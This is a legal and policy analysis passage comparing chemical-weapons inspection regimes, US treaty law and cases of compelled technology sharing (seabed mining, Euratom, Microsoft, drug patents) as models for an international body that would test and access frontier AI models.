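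When a treaty needs legislation to take effect, American courts will not usually enforce it before Congress acts. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Medellín v. Texas*. José Ernesto Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas. A treaty required the police to tell him that he could contact his consulate, but they had not done so. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must reconsider his case and about 50 others. The United States had undertaken in the UN Charter to comply with that court's judgments, and President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply with this one.

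The Supreme Court held 6–3 that neither the judgment nor the president's instruction bound the Texas courts. A treaty has the force of domestic law only if it is "self-executing", meaning that its terms show it should apply without further legislation, or if Congress has passed a statute to implement it. Texas executed Medellín that August, which left the United States in breach of an obligation its courts could not enforce.

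A treaty promise to "ensure access" to frontier models would probably have the same weakness. Negotiators could try to write a self-executing treaty, but the Senate often declares that a treaty it approves is not self-executing. American lawyers also generally accept that only a statute can create a crime.

### Declarations and inspections

The Convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three schedules, according to their danger and commercial uses. Companies that handle more than a set quantity of a chemical report to their national authority, which prepares the country's declaration to the OPCW. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year must declare its production, and the OPCW can inspect the site if production there exceeds 200 tonnes.

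Britain's authority is an office in the energy ministry that handles declarations, inspections and licences under a 1996 law, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The system depends heavily on such offices, because if a company leaves a plant out of its report and the authority does not notice, the OPCW will probably never put that plant on its inspection list.

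The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025.

| Type of site | What it handles | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents such as sarin and ricin, in small amounts for research, medicine or protection | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Weapon ingredients and toxic chemicals with limited commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, from which mustard gas can be made | 49 |
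| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Large amounts of organic chemicals that are on none of the lists | 130 |

The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In March 2026 its director-general warned that it might miss the 2026 target because of poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

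These were routine inspections, which imply no suspicion. The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice of a visit to a Schedule 2 site and 120 hours for a Schedule 3 site or an unlisted plant. Inspectors look at equipment and records, and sometimes take samples, to check whether the plant matches its declaration. The treaty limits inspections to four days at a Schedule 2 site and one day at the other two types unless the host agrees to an extension.

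A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site in that country, declared or not. The host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block the request only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The host can still negotiate what inspectors see inside, and the treaty allows the host to take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches.

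No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first quarter-century, although member states have repeatedly told the organisation to be ready for one (OPCW, 2025). *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, instead of launching airstrikes. Governments probably hold back because an accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, looks foolish if inspectors find nothing, and invites a challenge in return. An AI treaty that relied on governments to accuse one another might face the same problem, so regular tests of every frontier model would be a safer basis.

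National authorities can also be too weak to carry out their duties. In August 2025, Syrian chemical weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised Syria's national authority to keep them there. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and officials from the authority said they did not know where they had gone. The next day the Syrian government said the cylinders had been taken away in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. The authority had existed in its new form for only three months, and it evidently had little control over the army.

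### The Confidentiality Annex

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would take their formulas, so the Convention includes the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. The annex binds members as fully as the main articles, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, a US government document. Much of it resembles the IAEA's rules on minimum information, sensitive drawings and managed access. Inspectors also may not record anything they happen to see that is unrelated to compliance.

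OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the ban on disclosing confidential information has no end date. The director-general can discipline staff who leak and, in serious cases, lift their immunity from prosecution. But the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. A special commission can hear a dispute between a member state and the organisation, but the annex gives the injured company no claim of its own.

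These rules mostly address careless or dishonest staff, but hackers are also a threat. In about the five months before the March 2026 statement, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and at least one advanced malware campaign. An international AI body that stored model weights would be a far more attractive target.

### The American terms of entry

The U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* sets the conditions for inspecting American plants. The State Department is the national authority, and no inspection can go ahead without its authorisation. For a routine inspection, the department must notify the plant's owner in writing within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, or as soon as possible after that.

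The government must then ask for the owner's consent. Under section 305, the owner may withhold it "for any reason or no reason", and the government then has to go to a judge. For a routine inspection, it needs an administrative warrant. To get one, it must show, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection and that the OPCW selected it under the treaty's procedures. It does not have to show that the company has done anything wrong.

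A challenge inspection without consent requires a criminal search warrant, based on probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. A foreign government's suspicion might meet the treaty's requirements without convincing a judge that there is probable cause. Inspectors could therefore find it harder to enter a plant that another country suspects than one they picked at random.

The warrant rules follow *Marshall v. Barlow's*, a Supreme Court case from 1978. A federal safety inspector came to an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho, and its owner, Bill Barlow, refused to let him into the working area without a warrant. The law allowed inspections without one, but the Court ruled that the inspector needed one because the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches covers business premises as well as homes. The Court made the warrant fairly easy to get, since an agency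 can qualify by showing that it chose the business under a neutral inspection plan.

US law makes an exception to the warrant requirement for inspections of a few industries with a long history of close regulation. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, so AI developers would be unlikely to qualify today.

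A treaty cannot remove this protection. Clarice Covert, a civilian, killed her husband, an American airman, in England. A US military court tried her without a jury, as an agreement with Britain allowed. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Court ruled that she was entitled to a civilian trial. The lead opinion, which four justices supported, said that no agreement with a foreign country can free the government from the Constitution. The same rule would apply to an AI treaty that promised inspections without warrants.

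Once the government has consent or a warrant, obstructing the inspection is illegal. The civil penalty is up to $25,000 a day, and anyone who knowingly obstructs can also be fined under criminal law or imprisoned for up to a year. A federal court can order the company to comply. An FBI agent must accompany the inspectors, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons, which are exempt under *Title 22* of the U.S. Code. Staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not join them, presumably so that companies need not fear that the visit will double as an environmental or safety inspection.

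### Secrets, samples and the president's veto

The US Congress also gave companies a remedy for leaks, which the OPCW does not compensate. Under section 103, a company can sue the US government if an international inspector's actions amount to a taking, meaning that the government has in effect acquired the company's property. The company must first give a year's notice, during which the State Department seeks redress through diplomacy. In court, the company must present initial evidence that someone disclosed or took its information without authorisation. The government must then disprove the claim. If the government loses, the Act directs it to recover the money and requires it to impose sanctions of at least ten years on the inspector responsible.

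The Convention allows inspectors to send samples to OPCW-approved laboratories in other countries. In its 1997 resolution, the Senate approved the Convention on the condition that no sample collected in the United States would go to a foreign laboratory, and section 304 of the Act made that condition law. This protects companies from foreign analysts who might work out a formula, but it means other governments must accept results from laboratories in the United States.

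Section 307 goes further by letting the president refuse an inspection of any facility if the inspection may threaten national security. The Convention contains no such exception, so a president who used it to block a valid challenge inspection would be breaking the treaty while complying with US law. Critics warned at the time that other governments would copy the exception, and it is hard to see how the United States could object if they did.

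These terms helped get the treaty through the Senate, though they may seem to defeat its purpose. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, only seven votes more than the required two-thirds, and attached 28 conditions. Without the protections for companies, the Convention might not have applied to the United States.

### Bond and the reach of the 1998 Act

The Act also makes it a crime for individuals to use chemical weapons, which it defines to include almost any toxic chemical not intended for a peaceful purpose. After Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend, she spread irritant chemicals on the friend's car, mailbox and front door. The friend burned her thumb, and federal prosecutors charged Bond under the Act.

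In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction on those charges. Six justices said that Congress had not made clear that it wanted a law against chemical warfare to cover a local assault, which is normally a matter for the states. They did not decide whether a treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack. The Court had suggested in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) that it can. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas wanted to reject that idea.

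The constitutional question matters less for AI, because a developer that sells its model nationwide plainly engages in interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate without a treaty. The narrow reading of the Act is more relevant, because a court might well also read narrowly a law that covered "any AI system capable of serious harm". Congress would do better to specify which kinds of model the law covers and what access their developers must provide.

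### The biological weapons protocol

A similar plan for biological weapons never got as far as national laws. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons but has no inspectors. From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to add them, and in March 2001 the Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, circulated a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare sites such as vaccine plants and high-security laboratories. An international organisation would have visited some of these sites at random and investigated suspected violations.

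On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. He said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk without making it much easier to catch cheats. The other governments did not proceed without the United States, and later talks had not created an inspectorate by 2025.

Drug companies had better reasons to worry than most chemical companies. The microbe that makes a medicine can itself be a trade secret, and someone who takes a few cells can grow more. Model weights pose much the same problem and are even easier to copy.

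Supporters of the protocol thought the American objections were badly overstated. Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory, and his co-authors Malcolm Dando and Nicholas Sims called the rejection a huge mistake. They had a good case on business secrets, because the host country would have decided how much visitors saw during a random visit, and American chemical companies were already receiving inspectors with stronger rights.

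Mahley's doubts about detection are harder to dismiss. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe and clean up within days, and a host that controls access can steer visitors away from it. Supporters replied that the visits would deter cheating and build a picture of each country's activities, even if no single visit proved much. That is probably true, but the benefit was modest for the burden involved, which made it hard to win support for the protocol in Washington. A weak AI inspectorate could likewise alarm companies without getting enough access to reassure governments.

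### An order to an American AI developer

Suppose a treaty gives an international body the right to test each frontier model for 20 working days before release. The body asks a developer in San Francisco for white-box access (access to the model's inner workings) on the developer's servers, and the developer refuses. The table shows how far current American law would support an order to comply.

| Step | What existing law supports | What new legislation would have to add |
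|---|---|---|
| Joining the treaty | The president can negotiate it, and two-thirds of the senators voting can approve it; both houses could instead approve an agreement by simple majority | Nothing beyond that approval |
| Binding the developer | Congress can regulate commercial AI models under its power over interstate commerce | A duty to give evaluators access, with a clear definition of the models it covers |
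| Running the scheme | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models by agreement | Power to demand access, make rules and bring in foreign evaluators |
| Getting past a refusal | Judges can issue administrative warrants for inspections that a statute authorises | A neutral way to select models, and a procedure for warrants or access orders |
| Protecting secrets | Trade secret law and contracts cover many leaks, but international staff may be immune from lawsuits | Secrecy rules for the evaluators, and a decision on who pays for a leak |
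| Enforcing the order | Courts can enforce a valid order | Penalties, and a right for the government to ask a court to compel access |

If the developer agreed to the tests, most of the legislation would be unnecessary, provided that the government did not block foreign evaluators. Current law does not provide a way to compel a developer that refuses. The government came closest in 2023, when President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to order developers to report their safety tests to the US government. The order gave no international body access to a model, and President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

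An AI statute would have to differ from the 1998 Act. A chemical inspector can learn a great deal by walking around a plant, but AI evaluators depend on the developer's engineers to open an account, provide computing time and perhaps prepare a version of the model without refusals. A warrant to enter the building would not secure that help, so the statute would have to require it. After *Patel*, the statute would probably also have to let the developer ask a judge or other neutral official to review the demand before it faced a penalty. The 1998 Act also keeps research data out of inspections unless the Convention requires it, and research data is most of what evaluators would want to see for an unreleased model.

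The penalties would need changing too. A fine of $25,000 a day comes to about $9 million a year, which a leading developer could easily pay. A court order would be more effective because defying it is contempt of court, but appeals could last longer than the 20-day test. The statute could keep the model off the market until the test was complete, so that delay would hurt the developer more than the evaluators.

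Some lawyers might object to foreign evaluators exercising any official power. In 1998 the law professor John Yoo argued that OPCW inspectors were doing the work of US officials without the appointment that the Constitution requires. The usual reply is that the inspectors work for an international organisation and report on compliance, while the US government obtains the warrant and enforces it. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the point. An AI law would be easier to defend against this objection if it divided the work the same way and left any decision to block a model to an American agency.

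The president would probably demand a national-security exception like section 307. That exception could shield as many frontier models as an exclusion modeled on the one in the US agreement with the IAEA. Congress could narrow it by requiring the president to explain each refusal in writing and offer the evaluators another way to answer their question.

The Senate would probably also want a version of its rule on samples, requiring weights and detailed test records to stay in the United States. That would be a sensible protection against theft, but foreign governments would have to trust results produced on American computers. Evaluators could rely less on that trust by bringing their own test questions and first running them on a model whose answers they already knew. This would expose crude tampering with the equipment, but a determined developer might still show them a different model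 from the one it planned to sell.

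## International attempts to require the sharing of private technology

Chemical weapons inspectors examine a company's technology but do not transfer it to others. Governments have sometimes gone further and tried to make companies share technology with competitors, poorer countries or a public body. The main attempts concern deep-sea mining, nuclear fuel, computer software and medicines. Only the software attempt forced a leading company to hand over secrets it had fought to keep.

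### Deep-sea mining

In the 1970s, governments expected companies to soon start mining the deep ocean floor at a good profit. Parts of it are covered with polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Most lie outside any country's waters, and the UN had declared them the "common heritage of mankind", but only a few companies from rich countries had the equipment to collect them.

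The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention created an International Seabed Authority to control seabed mining, and a company called the Enterprise to mine on the Authority's behalf. Anyone applying for a site had to propose an area large enough for two mines. The Authority would reserve half of it for the Enterprise or a developing country, but the Enterprise would still need equipment to mine it.

Article 5 of Annex III to the United Nations Convention tried to fill that gap. Every mining contract had to include these promises by the contractor:

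- If the Authority asked, the contractor would supply the Enterprise with the technology it used at its own site, on "fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions".
- For technology that belonged to someone else and was not on the open market, it would get the owner's written assurance that the Enterprise could have it too. Without that assurance, the contractor could not use the technology itself.
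- If the Enterprise asked, the contractor would buy the right to pass on such technology, provided that this did not cost it much.
- It would do the same for a developing country that wanted to mine the reserved half of the area, unless the Enterprise had already made a request.

The article defined technology to include equipment, designs, manuals, training and technical advice, so the Enterprise could have asked for the know-how as well as the machines. Suppose a contractor lifted its nodules with a pump that a Japanese firm made only for selected customers. If the firm refused to let the Enterprise have the pump, the contractor would have had to find another one.

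The Enterprise could ask for a contractor's technology only if it could not buy equally good technology on the open market, and it had to pay. The contractor's duty to share would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. If the two sides disagreed about the price, either could go to binding arbitration, and a contractor whose offer was too high had 45 days to improve it. A contractor that broke its promises could be fined or lose its contract.

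The Authority could impose requirements on companies directly because they had to sign a contract with it to mine the seabed. Companies that did not want to mine there owed nothing, but those that did had no other lawful way to do it. If contractors did not provide what the Enterprise needed, a group of governments had to take "all feasible measures" within their own legal systems to get it.

### The US refusal and the 1994 agreement

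On 29 January 1982, President Ronald Reagan set out his conditions for joining the Law of the Sea treaty (Reagan Library, 1982). He said that, to win Senate approval, the treaty should not provide for "the mandatory transfer of private technology". The conference made some concessions to companies that had already invested in seabed mining, but it kept the duty to share technology. It adopted the text on 30 April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions and the United States voting against.

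Reagan announced on 9 July that his government would not sign. He noted that the countries voting against or abstaining produced more than 60% of the world's economic output, and he listed five groups of problems with the mining rules (Reagan Library, 1982). One group included technology transfer. The others concerned deterrents to investment, American influence over decisions, amendments that could bind the United States without its approval, and access to sites for future miners.

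It is hard to say how much the technology clause mattered on its own. The Heritage Foundation's *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* cites a diary entry as proof that Reagan would have refused even without the seabed provisions. His public statement suggests otherwise, because it described most of the treaty as consistent with American interests. Other industrialised countries had similar complaints, and Britain and West Germany did not sign either. Stoll's *The Transfer of Technology under the Implementation Agreement* (1995) attributes the ten-year delay in the Convention's entry into force mainly to these countries' resistance to the mining rules. Stoll notes that the Convention's other technology clauses, which mostly put duties on states rather than private companies, caused little dispute.

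By 1990 the expected mining boom had not arrived, and many governments had lost their enthusiasm for state-run economic schemes. The UN secretary-general began informal talks to persuade the industrialised countries to join. These talks led to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which overrides the original mining rules wherever the two conflict. It cancels the technology clause: "The provisions of Annex III, article 5, of the Convention shall not apply."

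Under the replacement, the Enterprise and developing countries must look for technology on the open market or through joint ventures. If they fail, the Authority "may request" help from contractors and their sponsoring states. Governments promise to cooperate and to make sure their contractors do, but any help must be consistent with protecting intellectual property. The agreement also freed governments from having to finance the Enterprise's first mine.

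President Bill Clinton told the Senate that October that the agreement met the American objections (White House, *Text of a letter from the President to the U.S. Senate*, 1994). Removing the duty to share technology brought in several industrialised countries, including Germany, which joined the Convention within days, and Britain, which joined in 1997. It did not bring in the United States, which had objected most strongly. The Senate has never voted on the Convention, and the United States was still not a party in January 2026 (Perkins Coie, *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point*, 2026).

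Nobody ever used Article 5. The Convention took effect on 16 November 1994, and governments began applying the new agreement provisionally the same day. The Enterprise has no mine or staff of its own, and in 2026 an interim director general was still managing its affairs (International Seabed Authority, 2026). It could become independent if a joint venture with it followed "sound commercial principles", a phrase that neither treaty defines (International Seabed Authority, 2025). No commercial deep-sea mining had begun anywhere by November 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026).

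American citizens and companies can bypass the Authority by applying to their own government, under a 1980 US law, for permission to mine in international waters. In January 2026 the US subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that this area partly overlaps areas where two of the firm's other subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority. The company expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

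In July 2025 the Authority opened an inquiry into whether the company was still keeping to its contracts, and the two subsidiaries challenged it before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in June 2026. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) notes that the legality of the American route under international law is disputed. The duty to share technology no longer applies, so the company is not using this route to escape it. But an AI developer that disliked an international regulator's terms could try the same route if its home government stayed outside the treaty and offered its own permit.

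### Euratom's ownership of nuclear material

In 1957, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg accepted much stronger powers when they created the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. They expected uranium to be scarce and wanted every country to get a fair share. Euratom now has the same members as the European Union, and the European Commission runs it.

Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty gives the Community ownership of "special fissile materials" (plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233), even when they are in private hands. Formally, this goes well beyond anything in the IAEA Statute and resembles the ownership that Bernard Baruch proposed for his international authority in 1946.

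The next article greatly limits the Community's ownership by giving anyone who has properly acquired the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to safeguards and the treaty's other rules. A power company can burn its fuel, and it bears the loss if the price falls. The safeguards do not cover material being prepared for military use, so the Community does not own that material, and the treaty did not block the French nuclear bomb.

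Euratom's ownership of fissile material had little commercial effect, as Britain's departure showed. When Britain's transition out of the EU and Euratom ended in December 2020, legal title to the fissile material in Britain mostly passed to whoever already had the right to use it, and the power stations carried on as before.

The Euratom Supply Agency has more practical influence. Article 52 gives it an option to buy ores, other raw nuclear material and fissile material produced in the member states, and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, including those for imports. A company that mines uranium must offer it to the agency before selling elsewhere.

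The shortage never came, and the agency did not become the central buyer that the treaty's drafters had imagined. Under rules dating from 1960 and loosened in 1975, buyers and sellers negotiate their own deals and send them to the agency to sign. France bypassed the agency, arguing that the supply rules had lapsed, but the European Court of Justice ruled against France in 1971.

The best-known dispute over the option began around 1990, when the Portuguese uranium producer ENU could not sell its output at a price that covered its costs. ENU wanted the agency to use the option and asked it to make sure that somebody bought the uranium. The Court ruled in 1993 that the Commission had wrongly failed to answer ENU's complaint. The Commission then rejected the complaint, and the courts upheld that decision.

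The agency has been more willing to use its control over contracts. In 1994 it agreed to sign a German power company's contract only if the uranium did not come from the former Soviet Union, because it wanted to limit Europe's dependence on one region. The company sued, and the final ruling in 1999 went against it. The agency used this power over private business to exclude a supplier rather than to compel one to share.

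Articles 17 to 23 of the Euratom treaty also provide for compulsory licences, which allow the use of a patented invention without the owner's consent, normally for payment. Euratom can seek a licence for its own nuclear research, and a company can seek one for an invention that is essential to developing nuclear energy. The company must show that the patent owner is not meeting demand and that the company could meet it. The owner can refuse for a legitimate reason, such as not having had enough time, and is entitled to full compensation. If the owner also rejects arbitration, the Commission can ask the national authorities to grant the licence.

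No compulsory licence under these articles is publicly known. Most companies had little reason to want one, because reactor makers already licensed their designs to each other, and anyone buying a licence by agreement could also get drawings and training. Euratom could only encourage owners to share unpatented know-how by "amicable agreement".

The Commission has used its direct power over companies most forcefully to protect nuclear material from loss. In 1990 the German fuel manufacturer ANF Lingen mistakenly shipped low-enriched uranium to the United States. The Commission put the part of the business that kept track of nuclear material under outside administration for up to four months, and the Court upheld the decision in 1993. The member states had accepted such sanctions in the treaty, so the Commission could act without waiting for Germany to pass a law.

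### The Microsoft order

EU competition law produced the clearest example of compelled sharing. In September 1998 the American company Sun Microsystems asked Microsoft how Windows computers exchanged information with office servers, the machines that handle shared files, printers and user accounts. Sun wanted its servers to work with Windows as smoothly as Microsoft's did. Microsoft refused, and Sun complained to the European Commission.

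The Commission decided on 24 March 2004 that Microsoft had abused its dominant position. More than 90% of personal computers ran Windows, so a server that did not work well with Windows was hard to sell. The Commission fined Microsoft €497 million, partly for a separate complaint about its media player, and gave it 120 days to disclose the information on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

The order required Microsoft to disclose only its interface specifications, the rules that Windows machines followed when they communicated, and not its source code. A competitor would learn what messages to send and what answers to expect, but would have to write its own software to produce them.

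This duty did not depend on any contract or licence. Microsoft was an American company, and the United States had no say in EU law, but the Commission could act because Microsoft sold its products in Europe. The US government did not try to block the order. Its own 2001 settlement with Microsoft also required the company to license some of this information. But the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division warned in 2007 that the European approach could discourage innovation.

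Microsoft asked the EU's Court of First Instance to suspend the order during its appeal. The court's president refused in December 2004 because Microsoft had not shown that disclosure would cause it serious and irreparable harm. The company then produced thousands of pages of documentation, but the expert appointed to monitor compliance found them unfit for use. In January 2006 Microsoft also offered to license some of its source code. The Commission did not accept this as a substitute because programmers would still have had to work out the rules from the code.

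The court upheld the main part of the decision and the fine on 17 September 2007, though it found that the Commission had given the monitor too much power. It proceeded on the assumption that patents or trade secrets protected the information. Under EU law, a dominant company may still have to license such information in exceptional circumstances. In this case, the court looked for all of the following:

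- Competitors could not remain viable in a neighbouring market without it.
- The refusal was likely to eliminate effective competition there.
- Customers would lose new or better products that competitors would otherwise have developed.
- The company had no objective justification for refusing.

Microsoft did not appeal further. By then the argument had moved from the quality of the documents to the price.

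| Date | Event | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | Order to disclose within 120 days | €497 million |
| July 2006 | Commission finds the documentation still incomplete and inaccurate | €280.5 million, or €1.5 million a day for 187 days |
| October 2007 | Microsoft cuts its price, and the Commission accepts that it now complies | None |
| February 2008 | Commission finds that the earlier price had been unreasonable | €899 million, which the court cut to €860 million in 2012 |

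Microsoft originally asked competitors for 2.98% of their product revenue for the secret information and 3.87% for a patent licence. In October 2007 it settled for a one-time payment of €10,000 for the information and an optional patent licence at 0.4%. Samba, a free program that lets other systems act as Windows file servers, got the information that December through a non-profit foundation. Free software projects could hardly have used it on the old terms, since they have no sales revenue to share.

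Microsoft complied three years and seven months after the order, and nine years after Sun's request. The three penalties totaled about €1.64 billion. The daily fine of €1.5 million would add up to about €550 million a year, a little over 1% of Microsoft's revenue at the time, so the company could afford to keep arguing.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's current version of this power is the Digital Markets Act of 2022. The Commission designates very large platform companies as "gatekeepers", which must then follow a standard list of duties, so it no longer has to prove an abuse each time. For example, a gatekeeper that makes a phone's operating system must let other companies' products work with that system as well as its own products do, free of charge. One that runs a search engine must offer competitors anonymised data on what users search for and click on, at a fair price.

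Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences. In March 2025 the Commission told Apple in detail how to open nine iPhone connectivity features to other makers' headphones, watches and similar devices. Apple challenged the decision in court and has kept some new features out of Europe, which is one way a company can limit what it has to share.

In January 2026 the Commission also opened proceedings on what Google must do for competing AI assistants on Android phones, and on whether companies that run AI chatbots are entitled to its search data. Neither duty would require Google to share its model weights. The original act covers search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants but does not list AI models as a separate category, so a developer might have to allow competing assistants on a phone without having to share its own model.

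### Compulsory licences for medicines

Advocates of sharing AI technology may also look to medicines, because governments can override drug patents. The World Trade Organization (WTO) sets the rules in its agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS. The agreement includes the "transfer and dissemination of technology" among the objectives of intellectual property rules (WTO, 1994). But the WTO cannot order a company to share anything. TRIPS binds governments, and it only sets the conditions under which they may license a patent in their own territory.

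Under Article 31, an applicant must normally first try to get the owner's permission on reasonable terms. A government can skip this step in an emergency or for public non-commercial use. The owner gets "adequate remuneration" and can ask a court or other independent body to review the decision. The licence does not stop the owner from selling the product too.

India used this power in 2012 against the German company Bayer, whose cancer drug Nexavar cost about 280,000 rupees a month. An Indian company, Natco, had worked out how to make the drug and got a licence to sell it for 8,880 rupees a month. Natco had to pay Bayer a royalty of 6%, which the appeal board later raised to 7%. Bayer lost its monopoly but did not have to share any know-how with Natco.

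Article 31 also requires production under a licence to be predominantly for the domestic market. This made it hard for countries without drug factories to import medicines made under such licences, so WTO members agreed on an exception in 2003 and made it permanent as Article 31*bis* in 2017. The importing country must tell the WTO what it wants to import and how much, and the exporting country must grant a licence for that amount.

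The exception has led to only one known delivery. Rwanda notified the WTO in July 2007 that it wanted an HIV medicine from Apotex, a Canadian company. Apotex shipped 15.6 million tablets in 2008 and 2009, enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year. The company said it would not repeat the process under the same rules because it was too cumbersome. In 2021 Bolivia asked to import COVID-19 vaccine from another Canadian company, Biolyse, but Canada never granted the licence.

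Countries that issue compulsory patent licences at home can also face retaliation, even though TRIPS permits the licences. After Thailand overrode Abbott's patent on an HIV medicine in 2007, the American company withdrew applications to sell seven new products there. The US government moved Thailand to a more serious category on its annual list of countries with weak intellectual property protection.

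### COVID-19 vaccines and the missing know-how

In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed suspending much of TRIPS, including its protection of trade secrets, for COVID-19 products. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland resisted, and the United States supported a waiver only for vaccines. WTO members reached a much narrower agreement on 17 June 2022.

The decision lets developing countries license patents on COVID-19 vaccines for five years and export as much of the output as they like. It simplifies some procedures but does not require any company to disclose how it makes a vaccine. Supply already exceeded demand when the decision was made, and by early 2025 no country had told the WTO that it was using it. Members also failed to agree on extending the decision to tests and treatments.

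A patent licence gives permission to make a product, but not everything needed to make it. A patent has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The inventor often files it years before commercial production starts, so it need not include later work on factory production. For an mRNA vaccine, that work includes finding out how quickly to mix the ingredients, which suppliers are reliable, how to keep large batches consistent, and which tests reveal a bad one. Regulators also want data showing that the new producer's vaccine is safe and effective. Much of this information is secret, and some of it exists mainly in the staff's experience.

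The American company Moderna had announced in October 2020 that it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. No other company is known to have brought a copy of its vaccine to market. This is an imperfect test of whether waiving patents is enough, because Moderna could have enforced its patents after the pandemic and other companies owned related ones. But Afrigen, a South African company in a programme backed by the World Health Organization (WHO), also had difficulty copying the vaccine. In early 2022 it made a small laboratory batch based on Moderna's vaccine, using public information and help from scientists elsewhere. Moderna had declined to help, and the WHO expected that its help would have made the route to an approved vaccine considerably shorter.

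Brazil had a similar experience with a much simpler product. It licensed the patent on Merck's HIV medicine efavirenz in May 2007 and started importing cheaper versions from India, but its state laboratory didn't supply its own tablets until early 2009.

The WHO tried to get the know-how voluntarily. In May 2020 it launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool with Costa Rica and asked companies and laboratories to share patents, data and manufacturing methods. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, called the idea "nonsense". The pool received these contributions:

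| Date | Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Spanish National Research Council | An antibody test |
| May 2022 | US National Institutes of Health | Eleven technologies, including a stabilised spike protein used in vaccine design |
| August 2023 | Medigen, a Taiwanese company | Its COVID-19 vaccine |
| August 2023 | Spanish National Research Council | An experimental vaccine |
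| August 2023 | University of Chile | A method of measuring protective antibodies |

Public institutions made all of these contributions except Medigen's, which came three months after the WHO declared the global emergency over. Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca contributed nothing to the pool. AstraZeneca transferred its manufacturing process to the Serum Institute of India and other partners, but it chose them and kept control through contracts. The WHO also has supply contracts with makers of pandemic flu vaccine, but these mostly provide doses rather than know-how.

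Compulsory patent licences would be even less useful for AI. Developers protect frontier models mainly by keeping the weights and training methods secret, so a country allowed to use every patent a developer owned would still not have the developer's model.

### Who could bind the companies

| Case | Who could bind the company | What it could withhold | Position of the governments where the technology was based | Use of the power |
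|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-sea mining, Article 5 | The Seabed Authority, through the mining contract | Technology it did not use at its site | The United States, Britain and West Germany rejected it | None |
| Euratom | The Commission and the Supply Agency, under the treaty | Unpatented know-how; material for military use | Member states accepted it, though France contested the supply rules | Routine control of contracts; no known compulsory patent licence |
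| Microsoft | The Commission, under EU law | Source code | The United States criticised the policy but did not block it | Full disclosure after more than three years |
| Medicines under TRIPS | National governments, within their own territory | Know-how and trade secrets | WTO members accepted it, but some put pressure on countries that used it | Several national licences; one known delivery under Article 31*bis* |
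| WHO technology pool | Nobody | Everything | Not needed | Five contributions, one from a company |

No worldwide body in the table has made an unwilling company hand over its technology. Only the Seabed Authority had a written power to ask for know-how, and governments removed it before any mining began. The Commission can bind companies directly because EU members have given it lawmaking and enforcement powers that they have never given a UN agency.

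The Microsoft case also shows that a company can sometimes be forced to share technology without its home government's agreement. Microsoft could have escaped the order only by giving up one of its largest markets, whereas an AI developer would lose little by leaving a small country. A worldwide regulator would need its larger members to close their markets to a developer that refused to share, and the United States is unlikely to do that to an American company for the benefit of foreign users.

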